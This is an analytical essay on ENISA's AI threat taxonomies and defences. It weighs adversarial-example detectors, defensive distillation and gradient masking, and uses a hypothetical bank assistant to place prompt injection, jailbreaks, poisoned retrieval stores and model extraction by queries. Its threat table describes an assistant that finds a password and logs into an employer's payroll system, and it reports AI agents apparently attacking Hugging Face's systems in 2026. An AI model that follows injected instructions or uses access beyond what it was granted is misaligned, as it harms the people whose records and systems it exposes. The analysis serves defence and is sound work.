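Another control is to detect altered inputs. ENISA's example is a detector subnetwork, a small neural network attached to the main one and trained to tell altered inputs from normal ones. An attacker can try to fool the detector too, and one who knows both networks can look for a change that makes the main network err without triggering the detector.

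ENISA's reference list includes Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods". Annex C cites it for resilient model design and differential privacy, but not for detection, where readers would need it.

Even a detector that nobody attacks directly can produce too many false alarms. Suppose one application in 1,000 is altered, and the detector catches 90% of altered applications but wrongly flags 2% of normal ones. Among 100,000 applications, it flags 90 of the 100 altered ones and 1,998 normal ones. Only about 4% of the alarms are real, so staff may soon stop taking them seriously.

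### Defensive distillation

ENISA recommends choosing a more resilient model design, such as defensive distillation, which it says may help deep neural networks deal with evasion. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the method as training one network and using its outputs to train a second. These outputs are soft labels, meaning probabilities such as "70% cat, 30% dog", whereas an ordinary label would just be "cat".

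A setting called temperature controls how soft the probabilities are. A network first gives each class a number z, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

The developer trains both networks at a high temperature T, and then sets T back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

Suppose T is 20 during training and the numbers for "cat" and "dog" differ by 40. Divided by 20, the difference is 2, which gives a probability of about 88% for "cat". At a temperature of 1, the difference is the full 40, and the probability of "dog" falls to about 4 in a billion billion. A tiny change to the picture then barely affects the probabilities, so the gradient is practically zero. An attacker who relies on the gradient fails because it no longer shows how to change the picture, although harmful changes may still exist.

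Distillation initially cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, as a later critique acknowledged. But in July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner) showed that the protection depended on the large numbers entering the softmax function. Carlini and Wagner scaled these numbers down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and tested it on images of handwritten digits. The attack made the network assign 96.4% of the images to a class chosen by the attacker, while changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

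That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), two of the technique's inventors, defended it in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They reported that it stopped both the fast gradient sign method and the attack they had originally tested it on. This is consistent with its failure against an attack designed to defeat it, because the attacks it stopped were designed without it in mind.

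A few weeks later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented three new attacks that succeeded every time on networks with and without distillation. They also found that an attacker could break the defence with altered inputs that fool one model with high confidence and still work on another, so the attacker doesn't need the protected network's gradient.

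Distillation still had one practical advantage, since the developer does not have to generate altered inputs. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* reports that Papernot and McDaniel pointed to this in a later, modified version of the technique. The tutorial also reports that distillation made little or no difference in a test on networks that process text.

ENISA recommended distillation five years after the first successful attack on it. The report's reference list includes *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* twice, but Annex B cites it only as a source on evasion, and Annex C does not mention it alongside distillation. ENISA therefore had the information, but the word "may" in its definition is too weak a warning, and an engineer who started from Annex C would have had to discover the problem independently.

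### Gradient masking and giving out less information

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) observes that distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the weakness that the gradient would reveal. ENISA names gradient masking in Annex C as its only example of how to reduce the information that a model gives out.

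Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference held that year. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They found three forms and developed a way around each. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes all three. Some defences shatter the gradient, so that it doesn't exist or is wrong. Others make it random by changing the network or the input at each use. The third kind runs a network repeatedly on its own output, until the gradient becomes extremely large or nearly disappears.

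ENISA's reference list does not include this study. Gradient masking is an odd example for this control, because people who use a model through a website never see its gradient. The control's definition more usefully recommends returning only the predicted class, without the probability.

The bank's filter shows how much this helps. An attacker who saw the exact score could copy the filter with four queries. If the bank returns only "blocked" or "passed", the attacker can set two of the three values to zero and search for the point where the answer changes. For the amount requested, this point is 0.25. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate the point to within about a thousandth of the original range. Three such searches take about 30 queries and give the ratios between the weights. The attacker needs nothing more, because doubling every number in the filter would leave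 its decisions unchanged.

ENISA acknowledges that minimal information is often enough for an attack and that attackers may get around this control by using more queries. The obvious next step would be to limit how many queries each person can make, but none of the 37 controls explicitly mentions this. A related control advises organisations to reduce the information available about the model, for example by not publishing it as open source, though ENISA notes that users and developers sometimes want open models.

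### Differential privacy and federated learning

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of a calculation. In ENISA's scheme, it counters oracle attacks and data disclosure. Its definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

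Here ε measures privacy loss and is unrelated to the ε in evasion. A small value means the results look almost the same whether or not someone's record is included.

If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer's record was in the training data, differential privacy with ε = 0.1 prevents the model's output from raising that estimate above about 52%. The limit is about 73% at ε = 1 and about 99% at ε = 5, which is almost no protection. ENISA's control specifies differential privacy "to a sufficient degree" but gives no value of ε or method for choosing one. A bank could therefore claim to have implemented the control at almost any level of protection.

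Differential privacy relies on random noise. To publish the number of borrowers who defaulted with ε at 0.1, a bank could add noise that typically changes the figure by about 10. This hardly matters if 2,000 borrowers defaulted, but it makes the figure useless for a branch where 12 did. Differentially private training usually limits each record's influence and adds noise to the parameter updates, which tends to harm accuracy most for small groups of customers. ENISA warns that the control can greatly reduce a model's performance.

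Differential privacy protects the records used in training, so it doesn't stop anyone from copying the bank's filter. It also doesn't stop an attacker from using the filter's weights and a customer's score to work out that customer's recent loan applications, if the customer was never in the training data.

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their records. ENISA recommends it as a control against data disclosure because nobody has to give sensitive data to a third party. Suppose one agency calculates a price of €3,000 per square metre from 100 house sales, and another calculates €2,600 from 300 sales. They can send only these figures to a coordinator, which weights the prices by number of sales to get a shared parameter of €2,700. Training a larger model repeats this kind of exchange many times.

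The updates that participants exchange can still reveal data. In a simple linear model trained on a single record, the update for each weight equals the model's error times the matching input value, and the update for the constant equals the error. If a bank sends updates of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.04 for the weights and 0.40 for the constant, the coordinator can divide the first three by the last to recover the customer's values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Combining many records in one update makes this harder.

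The control recommending federated learning conflicts with another on ENISA's list, which tells organisations to check all data that a model uses for anomalies. In federated learning, no participant can inspect the others' records, so a dishonest participant could poison its own share without anyone else seeing the false records. Annex B does not mention this conflict, because it matches each control to vulnerabilities and does not cover how the controls affect one another.

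### What ENISA concedes

ENISA ends the 2021 report with several warnings about its own controls. There is "no silver bullet" against attacks specific to machine learning, and attackers who adapt to a defence may get past it. Researchers do not generally test defences in a standardised way. Security measures often reduce performance, so they should be proportionate to the threat each application faces.

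These warnings are accurate, and the history of distillation illustrates the one about adaptive attackers well, but they are too general. ENISA attaches specific warnings to differential privacy, STRIP, input modification and several other controls, but none to distillation, detector networks or gradient masking, although the published evidence against these three was strong. A short note beside each of the three in Annex C would have been enough.

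ENISA argues that defences can still "raise the bar" even if attackers can bypass them, but how much they do so varies. Returning only a class raised the number of queries needed to copy the bank's filter from four to about 30, a modest gain for almost no effort. Carlini and Wagner defeated distillation with only small changes to a standard attack, so it was little obstacle to anyone who had read their paper. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but it addresses the model's weakness directly and doesn't depend on hiding the gradient.

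ENISA calls for benchmarks and wants them enforced, so that organisations use the methods that perform best. The report cites work on a common benchmark for poisoning attacks, but none of its annexes uses that work to compare defences. A benchmark would also have to be updated as new attacks appear. One built in early 2016 from the attacks then in use would have given distillation an excellent score, and enforcing that result would have required companies to adopt a defence that failed a few months later.

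Security also conflicts with explainability. ENISA wants models to be explainable, partly because the GDPR may require it, but notes that decisions that are easy to understand can be easier to attack. If a bank publishes its filter's three weights so that customers can check a refusal, a fraudster can use them to calculate the smallest change that would get past the filter.

Since no single defence is reliable, Kawamoto and colleagues recommend several layers of controls on different assets, including some outside the model, such as restrictions on who can send it inputs. The bank can easily add a control outside the model by taking the age of the account and the number of recent loan applications from its own records and the credit reference agency instead of the application form. The fraudster could then freely change only the amount. A shift of 0.15 in the amount lowers the score from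 0.6 to 0.3, and the filter still blocks the application. For inputs that an attacker fully controls, Annex B lists only input modification as a defence.

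## How complete the taxonomy is, and what it missed about generative models

An organisation that follows ENISA's tables will choose controls only for the threats listed in them. The 2021 list covers most known attacks on predictive models, which return a class, a number or a decision. It covers generative models, which produce new text, images or other content, much less well.

### Three tests of completeness

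Completeness can mean three things. Coverage means every known attack has a place in the taxonomy, exclusivity means each attack has only one place, and openness means people can add new attacks without rewriting the categories.

A taxonomy with a single category called "attacks" would pass all three tests but help nobody. Readers also need to learn something useful from a category, above all which controls to consider.

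The top-level categories in ENISA's 2020 report have high coverage, because "nefarious activity and abuse" includes almost any deliberate attack on a computer system. They are not mutually exclusive, since 21 threat names appear in more than one category. The 2021 list has far fewer overlaps, but ENISA gives no rule for choosing when two threats both fit.

ENISA warns that its 2021 taxonomy is "not meant to be complete or exhaustive when it comes to ML", but this warning appears in the chapter on algorithms and refers to the grid of 40 common techniques. ENISA gives no such warning about its list of threats, noting only that the list leaves out supporting infrastructure. It does state in the legal notice that the publication may not represent the state of the art, and in the conclusion it urges readers to keep watching for new threats. It is reasonable to judge the list by whether readers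 could work out where a missing attack belongs, rather than by whether it includes every attack.

### A survey that claims to cover more

In a survey that appeared in January 2023, Kawamoto and colleagues compare their taxonomy with earlier ones, including ENISA's, and claim that theirs includes "a larger class of damage and threats". Their taxonomy starts from the damage an attack does. The table shows the damage that attacks specific to machine learning can cause, with the closest entries in ENISA's 2021 list.

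| Damage | Attacks in the survey by Kawamoto and colleagues | Closest entries in ENISA's 2021 list |
|---|---|---|
| The system malfunctions | Data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion | Poisoning, evasion |
| The model uses up computing resources | Data poisoning, model poisoning, sponge attack | Poisoning, denial of service |
| Information about the model leaks | Model extraction | Oracle |
| Sensitive training data leaks | Information leakage attack, data poisoning | Oracle, poisoning |

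ENISA had included sponge examples, which are inputs built to make a model compute for as long as possible, so Kawamoto and colleagues are only partly right that earlier taxonomies omit recent attacks that exhaust resources. ENISA did not mention two newer uses of poisoning.

One use of poisoning is to increase the computation needed to run a model. Some processors save work by skipping multiplications by zero. If 60% of the values inside a neural network are zero, such a processor does only 40% of the multiplications. An attacker who adds training data that cuts the share of zeros to 20% doubles the work, even if the model's answers stay correct. The other use of poisoning is to make a model leak sensitive training data.

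Both fit ENISA's definition of poisoning, which covers changing an algorithm's behaviour "in a chosen direction". But the definition's only examples are sabotage and backdoors. A team that tested only for these would check whether the model's answers were right, and could miss that it had become slow or had started leaking information. Kawamoto and colleagues therefore mostly add useful detail to existing categories rather than new categories.

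The survey is better than ENISA's reports in other respects. It treats the system's operation as one of the two main parts of the lifecycle. ENISA mentions operation in its general description of lifecycles but doesn't give it a separate stage when mapping assets, threats and controls. The survey also lists possible attackers for each threat, based on who supplies the data, the pre-trained model and the training software. In 2020 ENISA listed threat actors but didn't connect them to threats.

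Kawamoto and colleagues cover fewer types of machine learning than ENISA. They deal only with supervised learning on data held in one place and leave unsupervised, reinforcement and distributed learning to future work. Developers usually train language-model assistants partly by reinforcement learning, so the survey is of limited help in judging what ENISA missed about them.

### NIST's taxonomy

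The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, numbered AI 100-2. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the March 2025 edition. The entry for it in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (OECD, 2026), still described that edition in May 2026.

This edition of the NIST report covers both predictive and generative AI, according to *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*, an article on the security news site HSToday. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion, data poisoning and privacy breach among their keywords. These correspond roughly to ENISA's evasion, poisoning, and oracle attacks or disclosure. They also list "large language model", "chatbot" and "abuse". None of ENISA's six threats of 2021 covers abuse, meaning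 the use of a working system for a purpose its owner did not intend. The previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), already included generative models among its keywords.

The two taxonomies are also built differently. According to the OECD entry, NIST's covers types of machine learning, the lifecycle stage of an attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Of these, ENISA marked only the lifecycle stage in 2021. It used the attacker's knowledge to define one sub-threat of evasion. It mentioned motives in its definition of poisoning and in its control on risk analysis, but did not classify attacks by them.

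The hypothetical bank's fraud filter shows why it helps to classify attacks along several dimensions. A fraudster can copy the filter's weights by sending it queries, and a dishonest employee can copy the file that contains them. ENISA calls the first an oracle attack and the second model disclosure. If the bank recorded goals and capabilities separately, both attacks would have the same goal and differ in the access they require, so it wouldn't have to choose between two overlapping names. The taxonomy would also be more open to new attacks, because a new attack may be a new combination of known goals and capabilities.

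The drawback is size, since two types of model, three stages, three goals and three levels of knowledge would already give 54 combinations, many of them empty. ENISA's 13 threats and sub-threats fit on two pages, which a small company is more likely to read.

NIST also revises its taxonomy. Its page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues lists a corrected file in April 2025 and, in June, an error to be fixed in a future revision. A taxonomy of a fast-moving field needs corrections like these as much as it needs good categories.

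### Generative models in ENISA's reports

In 2020 ENISA mentioned generative models as a tool for malicious use and, in its table of assets, as a way to produce extra training data. In a related threat entry, it warned that automatically generated data can make a training set less representative. It did not discuss generative models as systems that need protection.

The grid of algorithms in the 2021 report contains three well-known generative models. The table gives their entries.

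| Model | What it generates | Data environment | Learning paradigm | Gives probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Text | Supervised | Classification | Yes |
| GAN | Images and video | Unsupervised | Blank | Blank |
| WaveNet | Sound | Unsupervised | "NLP task" | Blank |

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. ENISA describes it as producing "human-like text" but puts it in the same category as algorithms that classify pictures as cats or dogs.

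A language model can reasonably be described as a classifier trained on labeled data. It splits text into pieces, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next piece. After "The customer repaid the", it might give "loan" a probability of 60% and "debt" 20%. Choosing among about 50,000 possible pieces is a classification task, and the label is the piece that actually came next. The text already contains these labels, so nobody has to add them. Researchers usually call this self-supervised learning.

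However, the classification describes only one step, and users receive the result of many. A text of 200 tokens has about 10^940 possible versions, whereas a classifier for cats and dogs has two possible answers. A tester can measure how often the classifier confuses cats with dogs, but nobody can list every text that an assistant should not write.

The "Yes" under probability is misleading for the same reason. If a model gives each of the 20 successive pieces of a sentence a probability of 95%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 36%. That figure measures how likely the model was to produce this wording, so a false sentence can score higher than a true one if it is phrased more conventionally.

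ENISA's sub-threat of label modification also loses its meaning for language models such as GPT-3. An attacker can change the label on a loan record without changing the income or the loan amount, but the labels in GPT-3's training text are the words themselves, so changing a label also changes the data.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. ENISA explains this correctly and reasonably classifies GANs as unsupervised learning, because the images need no labels. It leaves the learning paradigm blank because none of the types it lists (classification, regression, clustering, dimensionality reduction and rewarding) involves producing anything new.

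WaveNet's entry shows that the problem is in the grid. WaveNet predicts the next sound sample from the previous ones, much as GPT-3 predicts the next piece of text, yet ENISA put one under unsupervised learning and the other under supervised. It also listed WaveNet's paradigm as "NLP task" (natural language processing), which is a field of application. ENISA went beyond its own types to use "anomaly detection" for an algorithm called isolation forest, and it could have added "generation" in the same way.

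### What ENISA could have known

ENISA could not have listed prompt injection by name, because the term only came into use in September 2022, nine months after the second report. It refers to text that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction. Few organisations in 2021 had an assistant that read strangers' documents and acted on them.

Some of the relevant facts were already known, though. ENISA's only source for GPT-3 is the paper that introduced the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Few-shot learning means that a user can set the model a task by putting a few examples in the input. Given three English sentences with French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence, the model tends to translate the fourth. The input therefore determines both the task and the text the model applies it to, so someone who controls part of the input may be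 able to change the task.

Security specialists also knew the general weakness well. Since the late 1990s, attackers had been typing database commands into web forms and getting poorly written programs to run them. The standard fix is to send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally strict way to separate instructions from other text.

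Memorised training data was a clearer omission. By the end of 2020, researchers had got GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to reproduce names and phone numbers from its training text. ENISA's definition of oracle attacks is wide enough to include this, but a reader would not learn from its named examples, such as membership inference, that a model might simply print out private text. ENISA also cites two sources on GPT-3 and BERT, another language model, but neither in connection with a threat.

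Critics can therefore fairly fault ENISA for treating a text generator as an ordinary classifier, but not for failing to foresee how people would use such models two years later. ENISA's readers still had to deal with those uses.

### A language-model assistant at the bank

Suppose the bank gives its loan officers an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can read documents from applicants, search a library of lending rules, look up customer records and send emails. An officer asks it to summarise an application and check it against the rules.

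A program around the model first assembles one text from the bank's standing instructions (such as never to reveal one customer's data to another), the officer's request, the applicant's letter and the relevant passages from the library. The model then continues this text piece by piece. If the continuation is a command, such as "look up customer 4512", the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. The process ends when the model writes an answer for the officer.

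Developers can mark where each part of the text begins and train the model to give priority to the bank's standing instructions. This makes the model more likely to treat the applicant's letter as data but doesn't guarantee it, because the model processes the instructions and the letter in the same way, as parts of one text.

The next table compares the assistant's assets with ENISA's list of 72 from 2020.

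| Asset | Closest entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Web text used to train the model | Raw data, training data | Fits |
| The model's weights | Trained models, model parameters | Fits |
| The applicant's letter | Raw data | Partly |
| The library of lending rules | Data indexes, database management system | Partly |
| Tools and the permission to use them | Access control lists | Partly |
| The bank's standing instructions | None | No place |
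| The assistant's answers and commands | None | No place |

All three partial matches are flawed because ENISA assigns these entries to data ingestion or other stages before training, whereas the assistant uses the letter, the library and the tools every day after deployment. The definitions are more adaptable than the stage assignments. ENISA writes that collecting data for AI requires checking the permissions of people "as well as 'things'", so it had considered that software and devices need access rights.

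The standing instructions resemble hyper-parameters in that people choose them and the model does not learn them. But ENISA's hyper-parameters concern only the model and its training. An attacker who can rewrite the standing instructions can change the assistant's behaviour without touching its training data or weights, so the instructions need their own protection.

### Where the attacks belong

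The table below places eleven problems in the 2021 list of threats and vulnerabilities.

| Problem | Example at the bank | Closest entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | An officer tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and show a neighbour's record | Evasion | Partly |
| Indirect prompt injection | A hidden line in an applicant's letter tells the assistant to email customer records to a stranger | Evasion | Partly |
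| Jailbreak | An officer gets the model to write a forged payslip, which its developer trained it to refuse | Evasion | Partly |
| Memorised training data | A question makes the model repeat a private phone number from its training text | Oracle | Fits |
| Poisoned web data | Someone plants false pages that the developer later collects for training | Poisoning | Fits |
| Poisoned retrieval store | Someone adds a false rule to the lending library | Poisoning | Partly |
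| Stolen weights | An intruder copies the model file | Model disclosure | Fits |
| Costly queries | Someone sends thousands of long questions to run up the bank's bill | Denial of service | Partly |
| Harmful output without an attack | The assistant invents a rule that excludes self-employed people | Failure or malfunction | No place |
| Excessive permissions | The assistant can open every customer's record | Poor access rights management | Partly |
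| Unauthorised action without an attack | The assistant finds a password and uses it to enter an employer's payroll system | Failure or malfunction | No place |

Memorised data fits under oracle attacks because ENISA's example of one is someone who studies a model's inputs and outputs to retrieve training data. If the model reveals the phone number to an officer who was not looking for it, data disclosure is the better entry.

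Poisoned web data fits ENISA's taxonomy. The attacker acts before the lifecycle begins, because ENISA treats data creation as external to it. However, ENISA lists poisoning as a threat from data collection onwards, when the false pages reach the developer. The 2020 report is less helpful here because it assumed that data sources were secure.

A retrieval store is a collection of documents that a program searches to find material for the model's input. Someone who plants a false rule in the bank's library changes the assistant's answers without changing its weights. This meets ENISA's definition of poisoning, which includes altering data to modify behaviour, but it also alters an input to a trained model, as evasion does. Poisoning is the more useful label because ENISA's controls for it include access restrictions, and restricting who can edit the library would help. Cleaning the training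 dataset would do nothing, since the false rule was never in it.

ENISA's 2020 report has an entry for corrupted data indexes, but it covers crashes, lost connections, and attacks that slow down searches or reveal hidden items. It doesn't describe the bank's case, in which the index works correctly and returns the false rule.

Costly queries resemble sponge examples, but ENISA defines those as inputs that increase computing time and may stop the service. If each question costs two cents to answer, 100,000 ordinary questions cost the bank €2,000, yet a large provider may handle them without slowing down. The broader heading that Kawamoto and colleagues use, exhaustion of resources, suits this case better.

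The invented rule has no place in the taxonomy because nobody altered the input, the application is running normally, and ENISA does not count insufficient accuracy as a failure. ENISA does list bias as a vulnerability behind failures, so the taxonomy might cover a model that had learned to disfavour self-employed people, but it would not cover a one-off invention. There is a case for this exclusion, since a security team can't be responsible for every wrong answer. But a generative model can present a false statement to a customer as fluent advice, and an assistant with tools can act on it.

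Under ENISA's definitions, excessive permissions are a vulnerability rather than a threat. The matching control is role-based access control, which ENISA applies to what people may do to the model. For example, it includes roles for end users, who should not be able to change the model's configuration. The bank also has to decide what the model behind its assistant may do to the bank's records and email system.

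### Prompt injection and the small perturbation

ENISA defines evasion in terms of "small perturbations" to a model's inputs. For the bank's fraud filter, "small" meant that each of the three values could move by at most 0.15. Text has no such scale, because adding the single word "not" before "approved" reverses the meaning, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it intact.

An injected instruction can also be any length. A hidden line of 20 words makes up 5% of a 400-word letter, but an attacker could send a letter made up entirely of instructions. In direct prompt injection there may be no original input to alter, because the user writes the whole request.

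The mechanism also differs. The fast gradient sign method relies on a calculated change to the input that a person would hardly notice. An injected sentence such as "Send the customer list to this address" has its ordinary meaning. The attack succeeds because the developer trained the model to follow instructions, and the model wrongly follows the attacker's.

The formula for evasion is hard to apply to generative models because it needs a correct answer y and measures how far the model is from it. When an officer asks an assistant to summarize records, thousands of different texts would be correct. The assistant might also write an excellent summary and, in the same run, email the records to a stranger. In a jailbreak, the output may be accurate, and the fault is that the model produced it at all.

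These attacks still resemble evasion, because the attacker manipulates the input of a finished model without changing its weights. Indirect prompt injection is close to ENISA's example of a driverless car that brakes because of images projected onto a house. In both cases, the attacker leaves something in the surroundings and waits for the system to come across it. Some jailbreaks are even closer to the definition of evasion. With access to a model's gradient, an attacker can calculate a string of apparently meaningless characters that, when added to a forbidden request, makes the model comply.

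Whether the label is good enough depends on the controls that come with it. ENISA recommends modifying inputs, for example by transforming them. The bank could convert each letter to an image and extract only the visible text, which would remove a line in white type on a white background but leave any visible instruction. Adversarial training could teach the model to ignore instructions inside documents, though the developer could no longer define the permitted changes to an input by a maximum size. A detector could search letters for suspicious commands.

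If the detector caught 95% of such letters and an attacker sent 50, the chance that at least one got through would be about 92%, assuming each letter's chance was independent. The bank should therefore also limit what a successful attack can do. If the assistant can open only the record of the applicant whose file the officer is working on, the attacker gets one record instead of 50,000. If the assistant cannot send emails without an officer's approval, the attacker may get none.

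The taxonomy does not lead the bank to this solution. In the annex that matches vulnerabilities to controls, ENISA does not list poor access rights management under evasion. Human review appears in its examples only for checking data, not for approving a model's actions. A bank that classified prompt injection as evasion and read only that part of the annex would get some useful advice but miss the most important control.

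### AI agents and the list of threat actors

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running programs or visiting websites, with little or no human approval at each step. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), AI agents run by OpenAI probably attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation in July 2026.

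All seven kinds of threat actor in the 2020 report are people or organisations, introduced as groups that "may wish to harm AI systems". ENISA expected criminals and states to use AI as a weapon, and classed this as malicious use, which assumes a person with bad intentions. It did not consider an AI system carrying out an attack that nobody intended.

The payroll example in the table is simpler. The officer wants to confirm an applicant's salary. The assistant finds a password in an old email, logs in to the employer's system with it, and reports the correct salary. The officer did nothing malicious, and no outsider manipulated the assistant.

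Of the seven actors, the assistant is closest to the careless insider, who has access to an organisation's networks, as the assistant does, and causes harm without meaning to. If the bank treated the assistant as an insider, it would give it its own account with narrow rights and log its actions. This is sensible even though the assistant is not an employee.

The comparison does not hold outside the bank. The employer owns the damaged asset, and to the employer the assistant is an intruder. A bank that listed only threats to its own assets would miss this threat. ENISA's general category of unintentional damage is broad enough to include it, because it covers harm to "property or persons" without saying whose. But none of the 19 entries in that category describes a system that causes harm while working as built. The nearest is "Misconfiguration or mishandling of AI system", in which developers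 accidentally expose data or models or misconfigure the system.

ENISA's list of threat actors is partly meant to help organisations work out where harmful actions may come from. For that purpose, it should include the assistant, with the name of the person responsible for it beside the entry. If the purpose is to show who is responsible, there is a good argument for listing only humans, because software cannot be fined or dismissed, and calling the assistant a threat actor might distract from the people who gave it too much access.

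ENISA came close to the underlying problem in its pages on data protection, where it wrote that designers cannot predict every circumstance that may impair an AI system, and that people are at risk when the system's outputs are "not properly constrained". It didn't include this in its table of threats.

### How much the general categories still cover

In ENISA's defence, its list covers nine of the eleven problems at least partly, and it was written before most of them were common. The basic terms also still apply unchanged. In the example of the hidden line in the letter, the customer records are the asset and the injection is the threat. The vulnerabilities are that the model follows instructions in untrusted text and that the program lets it open every record. Narrower permissions are one control.

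Many of the controls are still useful too. ENISA tells organisations to check all the data a model uses, assess how trustworthy its sources are, and protect its integrity along the whole supply chain. ENISA lists this control for all ten lifecycle stages, including monitoring, so it applies to a letter that arrives after deployment as well as to training data. The advice to collect logs and analyse the risks of the whole application also holds for an assistant.

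This defence is strongest for stolen weights and poisoned web data, where the category leads directly to suitable controls. It is weaker for prompt injection, because permissions are covered under another threat, and readers will look there only if they already know that permissions are the main issue.

Deleting "small" from the definition of evasion would be the smallest change. Prompt injection and jailbreaks would then fit more easily, but so would a borrower inventing a salary on a loan form, which is ordinary fraud that a human loan officer might also miss. A separate entry for untrusted text that a model follows as an instruction would avoid this problem and give ENISA a place to list the controls that matter most for an assistant, such as narrow permissions and human approval of its actions.

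## Who has used the taxonomy, and how usable it is

ENISA wanted the many parties behind AI systems to manage threats with shared models and taxonomies, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA publishes report on AI cybersecurity challenges*. Few of them seem to have adopted ENISA's categories. No published study appears to have observed an organisation using either report, so the best available test of their usability is a worked example.

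### Citation and reuse

Reuse means applying ENISA's asset or threat categories to a system or building them into a tool, whereas a citation shows only that an author knew of the report.

| Work | Citation or reuse | What it took from ENISA | What it changed or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauri and Damiani | Reuse | The five steps and the six asset categories | Replaced the eight threat categories with STRIDE |
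| von der Assen and colleagues | Reuse | The 2020 threats, as one of three catalogues in a tool | Added estimates of frequency and financial loss |
| Kawamoto and colleagues | Citation | No categories | Built their own lists of assets, stakeholders and threats |
| ENISA Advisory Group (2025) | Citation | No categories | Does not apply |

Mauri and Damiani applied ENISA's method most thoroughly, but Damiani had sat on the working group that helped write the 2020 report. The tool by von der Assen and colleagues is the clearest case of reuse by outsiders. Both groups started from ENISA's lists and added a way of ranking threats, which the lists lack.

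Kawamoto and colleagues mention both ENISA reports in one sentence about earlier taxonomies. They classify controls by the asset each one protects. They also mark the controls that researchers have not studied enough, which ENISA's tables do not do.

ENISA's Advisory Group, which gives the agency outside advice, still cited the 2020 report in an opinion paper of June 2025. The group also recommended that ENISA create a structured process for reporting, validating and disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems. In conventional software, such processes give each flaw a public record. ENISA's reports describe kinds of weakness and don't record flaws in particular products.

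### The report on autonomous driving

On 11 February 2021, eight weeks after the 2020 report, ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Cybersecurity challenges in the uptake of artificial intelligence in autonomous driving*, by Dede, Hamon and colleagues (2021). Two of its six authors, Dede and Malatras, had edited the 2020 report, so any categories the two reports share are evidence of continuity within ENISA more than of uptake by others.

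The driving report has a different starting point, though. The 2020 report followed data through a generic lifecycle, while the driving report, as ENISA summarises it, sets out the policy background and then goes through the areas of a vehicle in which AI plays a role. This suits a carmaker, whose engineers already divide their work by function. It also makes it possible to discuss consequences, such as a car missing a stop sign because of a misread input, which a general list would describe only as a loss of integrity.

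Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that one recommendation was to assess the security of AI components regularly. It also quoted a commentator, Kirichenko, who thought the recommendations could in some scenarios guide the minimum measures a company should take. This view of how the report might be used doesn't show that any carmaker used it that way.

### ETSI's standards

The documented borrowing is by ENISA from ETSI, whose work it drew on for its 2020 lifecycle model. In 2021, ENISA also told readers to follow the standards of ETSI and other bodies.

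In 2025 ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, based on a code of practice from the British government. The requirements are grouped under 13 principles and cover a system from design to end of life, a stage missing from both of ENISA's lifecycle models. ETSI also assigns duties to particular roles, such as developers and system operators, and its list of stakeholders includes people affected by an AI system's decisions. ENISA's 2020 list of actors had no clear place for these people, such as a rejected loan applicant.

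ETSI and ENISA both organise protective measures by lifecycle stage, but several earlier publications did too, so the resemblance is not evidence that ETSI copied ENISA.

### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against five problems listed in the article.

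| Problem in Article 15(5) | Closest entry in ENISA's 2021 list | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: manipulating the training data | Poisoning | ENISA uses one term for tampering with data and with models |
| Model poisoning: manipulating pre-trained components used in training | Poisoning, compromise of components | In 2020 ENISA used "model poisoning" for replacing a legitimate model file |
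| Adversarial examples or model evasion: inputs designed to make the model err | Evasion | The Act does not require the change to be small |
| Confidentiality attacks | Oracle, model or data disclosure | ENISA separates attacks by method |
| Model flaws | None | ENISA would call a flaw a vulnerability |

The two lists overlap heavily, but they define "model poisoning" differently. Swapping a lender's finished model for a doctored one is model poisoning in ENISA's 2020 sense but not in the Act's, because nobody tampered with a component used in training. The lender would still have to guard against the swap under the general duty in the same paragraph of the Act.

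ENISA's list is also broader because it includes accidents, whereas the Act deals with errors and faults separately, in Article 15(4). ENISA's oracle attacks show why the Act needs an entry for confidentiality, because someone who copies a model by querying it doesn't alter its use, outputs or performance.

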